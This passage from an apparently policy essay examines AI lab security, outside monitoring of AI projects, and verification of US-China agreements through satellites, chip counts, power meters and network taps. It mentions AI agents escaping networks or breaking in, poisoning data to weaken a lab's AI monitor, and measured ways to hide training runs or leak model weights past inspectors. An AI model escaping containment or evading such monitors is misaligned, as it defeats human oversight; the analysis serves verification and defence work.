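This overlap makes the intermediate level of security in *Superintelligence Strategy* harder to maintain. A lab might accept that it should stay open to Chinese spies for the sake of stability, but it would still need to contain its own AI agents. If Chinese hackers can get data out of a network, a model that is good at hacking may be able to get out the same way. Labs will therefore probably keep strengthening their security, whatever strategists conclude about deterrence.

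The Trump administration has called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft recommendations that the National Institute of Standards and Technology produced in response.

Containment protects less against sabotage than against spying, because it mainly restricts what leaves a network, while training requires large amounts of data from outside. A saboteur could plant corrupted examples in that data, for instance to weaken the AI system a lab uses to monitor its other models. A rival that can no longer spy on a project might therefore still be able to sabotage it quietly in this way. Supporters of MAIM would have little reason to welcome that, because corrupting a powerful model's safeguards could cause the loss of control they want to prevent.

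### The cost in research speed

Estimates of how much SL5 would slow research are based mostly on reasoning about how researchers work. Under SL5, researchers would have to wait for approval to run many experiments, could share results with fewer colleagues, and might be unable to take large amounts of data out of the secure network. They might also lose the help of the newest models, and that loss would slow research more as AI systems took over more of the work.

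SL5 might slow safety research more than other research, because much of safety research is testing the most capable model in many different ways, which requires wide access to it. The task force hopes SL5 would allow more time for safety research, but a lab might, for example, gain a year before a dangerous model spread and get much less than a year's worth of safety work done.

The security changes of 2026 partly show how much tighter protection can slow a lab's work. OpenAI says securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays". It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also delayed a larger training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and its product teams had earlier stopped developing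 most new features.

OpenAI also estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitors. If monitored use took up half of a lab's computing power, monitoring would require about another 10 per cent of the total.

Two of the leading American labs accepted real delays in the middle of a race, which is weak evidence against the view that no lab will slow down for security unless the government makes it. But both labs had just suffered embarrassing failures, and their pauses were temporary, while the restrictions of SL5 would last as long as a lab stayed at that level.

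### Chinese labs

There is much less evidence about the defences of Chinese labs. Arnold argues that they are hard to infiltrate because of the Chinese government's power to catch foreign spies, but that doesn't establish where any lab falls on RAND's scale. The labs could still have badly secured networks, in which case American hackers might learn a good deal even if American agents could not recruit informants.

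The open release of many Chinese models doesn't settle how secure Chinese labs are, because a company that publishes some weights may still closely guard its unreleased models and research notes. Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek are about how the two companies obtain others' capabilities, not how well they protect their own.

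## What outsiders can tell about an AI project

There is little public evidence on how well Chinese labs protect themselves, but anyone who buys satellite pictures can learn a good deal about Chinese data centres. A state that wanted to deter a rival from rushing to build superintelligence would also need to know how many chips the rival has, how capable its newest model is, and whether AI systems have taken over its research.

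### Data centres

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, publishes *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, which counts the power capacity of each site's computing hardware. In the November 2026 update, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle comes first with about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

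None of these figures comes from a power meter. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts often learn of a site from a news report or company announcement and then look for it in satellite pictures. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation. The analysts count the cooling units and their fans, and use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat the units can remove. They then calculate the power of the computing hardware:

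$$\text{IT power}=\frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit}\times\text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two large fans each. The model gives them a capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matches the figure in a permit document. To estimate the number of chips, the analysts divide the hardware's power by the power that each chip and its share of the server need. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier.

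Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle that means roughly 740 to 1,450 MW, so the site could be smaller than Colossus 2. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Analysts once applied their cooling-tower model to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that had a different cooling system, and got an implausible 1,500 MW. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only about 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and most of the sites in it are American.

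A superpower has better satellites than Epoch AI and should do better. But Epoch AI also relies on building permits and company statements, which a government could make secret. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the pictures. Two governments arguing over a suspicious building would need a procedure that both accepted.

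Analysts have used the same approach in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia building by building. The analysts concluded that the first building was running in June 2025 because a picture showed signs that its cooling fans were moving. Later they looked for water vapour and parked cars. Their estimate of the whole site's power rose from 42 MW in June 2025 to 170 MW in August 2026, with chips equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. The latest revision, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, cut the power estimate from 184 MW to 170 MW and the chip estimate from 89,000 H100 equivalents to about 81,000.

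A rival comparing data centres also has to know which chips they contain, because power alone would be misleading. Horinger has about 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power but, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, because its Huawei chips do less computing per watt.

### Chips, hiring and company statements

Analysts can also estimate a country's total chip supply by adding up imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that its companies rent over the internet. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range is 3 million wide, about 37 times Horinger's capacity, so a large secret project could fit within the uncertainty.

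Outsiders can more easily estimate an upper limit on a country's AI chip output. Huawei, for example, is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. American officials could therefore rule out some surprises without finding every Chinese chip.

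Job adverts, conference papers and staff profiles show what skills a lab is looking for, and might reveal a mass move into secret work. But a lab can change direction by reassigning existing staff, and staff numbers become a poorer guide to its output as AI systems do more of the work. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

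Statements and leaks sometimes reveal what a data centre is for. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. Unnamed sources said the company would use them for inference, which means running finished models, and had no current plans to train models on them. A satellite could confirm that the building exists but not what it is for. Tying the site to inference wouldn't be wholly reassuring, because an intelligence recursion would also use inference to run a great many AI systems as researchers.

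### The surprise of DeepSeek's R1

R1 is the best-known case of a capability advance that people watching chips and data centres failed to anticipate. The AI Frontiers commentary quotes an article in The Cipher Brief, which reported that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers said they were surprised. According to the article, this suggested that the intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research to warn them.

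That inference is plausible but weak, because officials can be surprised by something their own analysts wrote about. The AI Frontiers commentary says only that R1 "possibly" shocked the intelligence agencies. DeepSeek had also released a preview of R1 in November 2024, and in December it published the weights of V3, the model it built R1 on, with a long technical report. Anyone who read Chinese labs' publications closely had some warning, so the episode is poor evidence that the United States needed better spies.

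People also dispute how much DeepSeek achieved with little hardware. Its report put V3's final training run at under $6 million, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments. Some people claimed that DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on ChatGPT's answers, according to a Cipher Brief opinion piece on unreleased models. If so, some of the advance came from American models, and counting DeepSeek's chips would not have revealed that.

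The surprise was limited, since experts cited in the same piece still put Chinese AI 7 to 10 months behind American AI. But American officials learned of R1 because DeepSeek released it. A company that kept such a model secret would have given them much less information.

### Models that stay inside the lab

Released models are easy to study. A foreign government can test them as any customer can, and can examine the inner workings of those whose weights are public. But released models show what a lab could do some time ago, and its newest models may be well ahead. For example, OpenAI has published proofs produced by a model it had not released. Mathematicians could check the proofs, but outsiders could not test how good the model was at hacking or AI research.

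The Cipher Brief piece warns that Chinese hackers who target internal models could know more about them than American national security leaders do. Beijing might then understand American progress better than Washington does.

The clearest evidence on unreleased models comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, unusual access. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that the speed-up is clear only when the data include internal models. Someone looking only at public models could see a jump when Anthropic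 announced Mythos and otherwise a steady pace. The post adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. A lab can therefore tell outsiders roughly how fast it is progressing while keeping its methods secret, although the outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a spy who stole all of it might not be sure how fast the lab was progressing.

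### A published figure close to the red line

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude performs. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as a way to let the public see what happens inside labs. By this estimate, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

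The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5, the level closest to an intelligence recursion.

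Anthropic calculated from internal records, including Slack messages, that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that labs have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

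In an outside review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) originally found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the size and wording of a staff survey, among other things, and said the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

Chinese officials would have more reason to believe a high figure than a low one, since under MAIM a lab that admits to nearing the red line invites sabotage. But a high figure could also impress investors, and it supports Anthropic's political position, because its chief executive had called for regulation and a slower pace of development days earlier, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A low figure would be much weaker evidence, because a lab that had crossed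 the line could stop publishing, change the definition or lie.

The figures also arrive late. August's came out in mid-September, and a fast recursion could make a lot of progress in a few weeks. A rival government could use the index to follow the trend at one company, but not as proof that the company was staying below the red line. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements, which would help if the rival trusted the evaluators.

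### What state-proof security would hide

The last column of the table assumes that a lab's security keeps out even the strongest foreign intelligence services. The entries are inferences from how outsiders learn each fact.

| Fact | Main sources without a spy inside | After state-proof security |
|---|---|---|
| Location and size of large data centres | Satellites, permits, company statements | Still visible, with less detail if permits become secret |
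| National chip supply | Trade and production estimates | Still known within a wide range |
| Hiring | Adverts, papers, staff profiles | Partly hidden by vetting and secret teams |
| Capability of released models | Testing | Unchanged |
| Capability of unreleased models | Company statements and published results | Hidden unless the lab chooses to tell |
| New algorithms | Papers and released models | Hidden until the lab publishes or releases something |
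| Whether AI systems run the research | Company statements | Hidden unless the lab tells, and hard to check if it does |

Claim B holds well for the first two rows. A rival could see where a lab's large data centres are and roughly how much hardware an attack would destroy, however good the lab's network security. That would be enough to monitor a limit on computing power like the one Abecassis proposes, at least for large sites, but not to monitor MAIM's main red line.

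Anthropic could, however, secure its Slack messages against every foreign spy and still publish an index based on them. China could then no longer check the index against stolen messages, but that matters only if its spies can read such messages now. If a secure lab also stopped releasing models and publishing results, outsiders could learn little about it except from its buildings and the chip estimates.

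### Smaller and scattered sites

Outsiders can easily spot an AI project's data centres only while frontier AI needs very large ones. Epoch AI warns that data centres below 100 MW are harder to find and could together hold a significant amount of computing power. For example, ten 95 MW sites would match the power capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre.

Training one model across ten sites requires the sites to work almost as one computer. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, describes a Chinese network that links 40 cities and supposedly achieves 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. The post includes no independent confirmation of that figure, and an efficient network doesn't show that anyone has trained a frontier model on it. The draft SL5 standard's rules on weight enclaves could make it even harder to spread training across sites.

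A project as large as Colossus 2 would still need over a million H100 equivalents if it were split across many sites. That is a large part of China's estimated supply, so a rival that tracked chips might notice that many were unaccounted for, even if it couldn't find the sites. But if better algorithms let a project run on only as much computing power as Horinger's first building, it would use less than 1 per cent of China's chips, too few to leave such a gap. In satellite images, it would look like an ordinary data centre.

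## Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Satellite images can't show whether a data centre trains new models or only serves customers. To reassure a rival, a lab would have to let it take a measurement inside the building that settles the agreed question and reveals very little else. Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s, because inspectors must be able to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how to build one.

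### The information barrier

The plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a warhead emits gamma rays. Their spectrum depends on which isotopes the warhead contains, how much of each, and how they are arranged, so a full reading would reveal much of the design. An information barrier is a computer between the detector and the inspector. It checks the full reading against a rule both sides have agreed on and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail".

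Some barriers apply a threshold. The one described in Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is high enough for weapons. Other barriers compare the object with a recording of a genuine warhead, such as one that inspectors picked at random from a missile. The comparison takes minutes instead of hours, but somebody has to store the recording, which is itself secret.

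The physics works, but it is hard for both sides to trust the computer. The British and Norwegian team tried its device on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, and by 2015 the device could identify weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The host worries about a hidden channel that leaks the reading, and the inspector worries about a hidden switch that makes the device show "pass" for anything. The inspector may want to examine the device after a measurement, but the host won't want to hand it over because it has handled secret data. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reported that almost thirty years of research had produced no system that satisfied both sides.

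Their own prototype runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have mapped the whole circuit. A chip designer in the 1970s is also unlikely to have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet thought of. Other researchers would rather rely less on digital electronics. Engel and Danagoulian (2019) showed in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* that encrypting the measurement physically was feasible, and *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* describes a new analogue barrier.

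In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) doubt that AI can follow this precedent. Nuclear inspectors can measure a physical property, such as the neutrons that distinguished banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s, and experts can check the result against an objective standard. Nobody can do the same for the harm an AI system might cause. This objection is strong against verifying what a model is capable of, but weaker against verifying what a data centre is doing, because inspectors can measure the power that computation uses and the data it moves.

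### Six ways to check a data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), says inspectors have to confirm both that a lab's declared work is what the lab says it is and that the lab isn't doing undeclared work. No single method does both. The table's entries on what each method reveals and misses are partly inferences from how the method works.

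| Method | What it could show | What else it reveals | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory with seals and cameras | Declared chips are present and have not moved | Total computing power | Undeclared chips, and what the declared ones do | Familiar from nuclear inspection, but untested on AI servers |
| Network taps | Data leaving the site match the declared work | Volume and timing of traffic | Work whose results stay inside | Design only |
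| Bandwidth limits | Groups of chips can't easily join one large training run | How the cluster is wired | Training that needs little communication | Proposal |
| Recomputed samples | A declared training run happened as described | Weights and data, to whoever can see into the checking facility | Runs that nobody declared | No facility that both sides trust |
| Trusted hardware | What each chip ran | Potentially a lot, unless the chip reports only a summary | Backdoors in the chip itself | Some features in use, none proven against a state |
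| AI inspector | Compliance with almost any agreed rule | Unknown | Whatever could fool or corrupt the inspector | Concept |

An inventory is the simplest of these. The lab would list its chips, and inspectors would count them, seal the racks and point cameras at the doors. But even seals need some openness from the host. In a British-Norwegian exercise in 2010, the host refused to explain how a container was built, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether a seal on it would work. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things still to be designed.

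Network taps would cover every cable between the data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that overwrites the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, releases packets on a fixed schedule, and computes a hash of the contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. The verifier gets only the hashes, and the lab keeps the data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the lab has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and checks that the result is the same. If the lab had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing it, however much traffic there was.

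This design partly avoids the problem that has held up warhead inspection, because it contains no processor that both sides have to trust. Passive splitters copy the light in the optical cables, so the lab can see everything the verifier's components send out, and the verifier can check the lab's components in the same way. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs, so neither can choose the result. Nobody has built the gateway yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could demonstrate it in a few months. The facility that reruns the data is a separate project and would still have to satisfy both sides.

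*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers restricting training by limiting the connections between chips, which wouldn't require recording any traffic. In large-scale training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large updates to the model, while chips that answer questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of 128 but give each group only a low-bandwidth connection to everything else, with enough capacity to send answers but too little for ordinary training. The method would become less effective as developers learned to train models with less communication.

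A verifier can check a lab's declared training by recomputing samples of it. The lab saves copies of the half-trained model and gives the verifier a hash of each. The verifier chooses a stretch of the run, and a separate cluster starts from the saved copy, repeats the training with the same data and compares the result with the next copy. The cluster has to hold the lab's weights and data, so both governments must be confident that it won't leak them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". A lab could also cheat by using code and data designed to fool a partial rerun, and Baker and colleagues want tests for these.

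Trusted hardware moves the check into the chip. Secure boot, for example, prevents a chip from starting with unapproved software, and the approved software could then log what the chip does. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But the verifier has to trust whoever made the chip, so China would be relying on Nvidia and the United States on Huawei. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that concluded that no single way of vetting a chip's design and manufacture is good enough against a highly capable adversary.

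The best experimental evidence on chip readings comes from Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use, and recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. They then carried out five rounds of devising disguises and retraining the software to detect them. On the hardest disguised work that the software had not been trained on, accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent. These results assume that the owner of the chips can't falsify the readings. Preventing that would require hardware protection.

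*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using an AI inspector that would examine everything and report a single verdict. This would be an information barrier, but a less transparent one than earlier designs. Kütt and Glaser used an old processor with 4,200 transistors because nobody could vouch for modern chips, whereas an AI inspector would need many modern chips and a model that experts can't fully interpret. Vaynman proposed that rivals build the inspector together, but Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that joint development gives each side a chance to plant a backdoor.

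### Checking that an inference site is not training

Suppose an agreement forbids a company to train models at a site with 100,000 chips, and the company declares that it uses the site only to answer customers' questions. Inspectors first count the chips and seal the racks. They then fit a meter to the incoming power cable, where the company can't tamper with it.

During large-scale training, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Chips that answer customers' requests don't share a rhythm. The rhythm of a real training run drifts because all the chips have to wait for the slowest one, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that follows it as it speeds up and slows down. The software needs only two power readings a second. When the operator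 wasn't trying to hide, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of recordings without training.

A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a 1 per cent error rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues solved this by combining the recordings into one judgement, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. They also tried eight ways of hiding a training run. The most successful escaped notice in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but the combined test caught 87 per cent of runs hidden this way within a day. Watching for longer would catch hardly any of the rest. In small-scale training, hiding a run took 93 per cent more computing power to produce an equally good model.

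If these figures held in practice, and one such site in twenty were secretly training a model, about 98 per cent of alarms would be correct. The spies in the earlier invented example, with the same odds, were right only 30 per cent of the time. But the power readings came from a simulation. A real site might produce many more false alarms, because innocent work that uses power in a regular pattern, such as processing a large batch of saved requests, could also set off the alarm.

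The meter is much worse at showing how much computing a site does, because some operations take far more energy than others. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) took measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and calculated that, at worst, power readings alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of a site's declared capacity. With the fullest set of additional checks, including rerunning the declared work, the figure falls to 5.9 per cent. At this site, that would be the output of about 5,900 chips, probably too few to train a frontier model from scratch but possibly enough to improve an existing one.

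Network taps would make a secretly trained model harder to use. If the company used it to answer customers, the answers wouldn't match those the verifier got by rerunning a sample of requests on the declared model. The company could still smuggle the new model out gradually, through tiny variations in ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. Labs could reduce the leak by making their models' answers exactly reproducible, and DeepSeek has published software intended to do that.

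A site that passed all these tests could still host an intelligence recursion, which would run largely on inference. A meter designed to detect training would register nothing unusual, and taps on the outside cables would miss results that stayed in the building. These methods therefore work much better for verifying a limit on training or computing power, such as the one Abecassis prefers, than for verifying MAIM's main red line. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on research itself, including methods for finding covert projects and monitoring high-risk organisations, as well as for checking declared chips.

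Verifying research limits would probably have to rely more on people. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could begin with little preparation, and that a capable state could probably get round the technical methods until they improve substantially. But nobody knows how well interviews would work on staff who were determined to lie.

### How security helps and hinders inspection

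Many of the measures that secure a lab would also make it easier to verify. The tap design works only if every cable leaving the cluster passes through the gateway and the cluster has no other connection to the outside, such as a hidden radio. A lab at SL5 would need almost the same perimeter to keep spies out. The cap on data leaving its weight enclaves would also slow down anyone smuggling a model out, though a cap would suit a training site better than a site that sends answers to millions of customers.

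A lab that keeps its secrets in a few well-defined places, rather than spread across laptops and chat messages, can show inspectors the rest of its site. If the weights stay inside an enclave and researchers discuss their methods only in secure rooms, inspectors can visit the power supply, the cable ducts and the loading bay without learning much. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that a host could even disclose some classified information, such as details of a site's physical protection, if it then changed its security arrangements to compensate.

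In a 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons site that stood in for a foreign dismantlement facility. The hosts had orders to put security first and to respond to requests but volunteer nothing. They withheld the building plans and restricted where the inspectors could go. The inspectors left without knowing how someone might divert material from the building, and they suspected that the host could fake the radiation measurement. The managed access that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows could fail in the same way at an AI lab. The exercise's main lesson was to agree on detailed procedures before anyone visits.

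Inspection equipment also gives attackers a new way into the lab. Researchers have worked out a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic signals, so a sensitive probe beside each chip could be used to spy. A meter on the building's main cable is much safer because it takes only a few readings a second, while a probe on a single chip's cable can take ten million. The gateway is riskier. In Cankaya and colleagues' layout, it handles decrypted traffic, so a flaw in it could expose the lab's data and its customers' data. It also delays and partly rewrites every packet, so a saboteur who took control of it could shut down the whole site.

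Baker and colleagues recommend vetting taps and sensors thoroughly, and requiring several parties to approve any use of them for enforcement. Supporters of MAIM might like inspection equipment that could also shut a project down, since they want states to be able to do so jointly. The lab would have to trust that its rival couldn't use the equipment alone.

Tight security would also weaken some of the monitoring methods that rely on people. A lab that vets its staff for loyalty and monitors them constantly will probably produce fewer whistleblowers, who are among the few sources that might reveal a recursion.

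### Three warnings from arms control

In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses this episode to warn designers of AI verification that technology alone won't settle how much checking is enough. He has in mind a US-China agreement to declare and monitor training runs above a certain size.

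Daley first warns that the data needed to prove compliance tends to contain valuable secrets too, as in Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Records that show how much training a cluster does may also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work.

He warns, as Vaynman did, that better monitoring can also make spying easier. Even a series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a lab runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and job adverts. A lab also has to consider what a future AI system might infer from data that a rival stores today.

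Finally, he draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgement. Opponents of a nuclear test ban correctly pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion, but they made the most generous assumptions about how easily a cheat could do it. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that verification is hopeless.

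Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads a state to release less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic critics in the other state cite that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. The argument is plausible, but his historical cases illustrate separate parts of the loop, and none shows better monitoring technology making an agreement harder to reach.

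Some of the new designs partly address the first two warnings. Daley asks for "filterability", meaning that the lab can verify for itself that the monitoring equipment collects only what the agreement needs. A slow power meter comes close, though years of readings would still show when a site was busy. The gateway sends out only hashes, which the lab can check. Daley mentions recent work that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that filterability holds across a whole system facing a hostile state.

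To address the political problem, Daley wants independent experts to test ways of cheating and publish how often the equipment misses them, but not how to carry them out. Governments could then argue over a measured error rate, like the 13 per cent of well-hidden runs that the power test missed, instead of everything that might go wrong. He also wants rivals to test equipment together before they negotiate. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the safer subjects for such cooperation, and the United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear monitoring methods together during the Cold War. But the scientific groundwork for the later test-ban treaty took two decades. If labs reach SL5 on the timetable that Thiergart and colleagues propose, they may shut out spies well before inspectors have equipment that works.

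Daley's proposal also depends on neither country expecting a small lead to become permanent. He argues that if the leading country expected this, it would have little reason to give its rival any warning. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear such a lead. If they are right, the leader would not accept monitoring without outside pressure, such as the threat of sabotage, even if the inspection equipment worked.

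## What governments and labs have agreed to disclose

While American labs were tightening their security in 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. This seems to fit claim C, that rivals will negotiate for information when spying becomes harder, but whether it supports the claim depends on what the two governments will tell each other and why they started talking.

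### The September agreement

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) describes efforts by the United States and China to cooperate on AI risks since a summit in November 2023. The two countries agreed to hold a formal dialogue on these risks during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York and discussed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results.

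The White House fact sheet, which Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, announces a channel for incidents and a dialogue with China "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. The seventh of eight points in China's list, reported in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), contains the same commitments in substance. The list also says that the two armed forces will soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention.

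The White House says both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*.

According to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, He and Bessent lead the dialogue because they already lead the trade talks, and they held the first session during the September round. This gave the dialogue senior leaders immediately, but it also ties the dialogue to a trade relationship that could break down for reasons unrelated to AI. Similarly, the collapse in relations over Ukraine helped keep New START inspections from resuming after the pandemic.

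### What an alert would tell a rival

Neither list requires a government to share any particular fact. The fact sheet doesn't define "incident", and Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that what each side would have to report is also unclear. In *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (17 November 2026), EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

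Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described what the channel might be used for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and said that both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

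A warning of this kind could prevent a war. If an American lab's agents escaped and damaged a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a prompt call from Washington would give it another explanation. But a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call. Under MAIM, states are supposed to be ready to sabotage each other covertly, so claims that an intrusion was an accident would be harder to believe.

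The channel would reveal much less about how far a project has got. An intelligence recursion that went according to plan would not be an incident, so a government could conceal one without breaking any promise to report accidents. Some alerts would still reveal capabilities. For example, a report that a model had escaped from a secure network would show how good it was at hacking. A lab might want its government to leave out details that would help a rival judge the danger. Triolo said whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

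He also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, a government could pass on only what the labs chose to tell it. Even with such a system, an alert might come late, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to discover their own agents' break-ins.

Bessent has described the AI channel as a way for either side to warn the other about its own models. The channel would be more useful for deterrence if each side could also ask questions, as the superpowers could in the Cold War's Standing Consultative Commission. China could then ask, for example, why an American data centre had suddenly doubled its power use. Neither government has announced a right to ask such questions or a duty to answer them.

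### The November meeting

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would be safer than sharing results, because a government can explain how it tests a model for hacking ability without revealing how well its best model scored. Sharing methods could also make later disclosures easier to interpret if both countries used the same tests.

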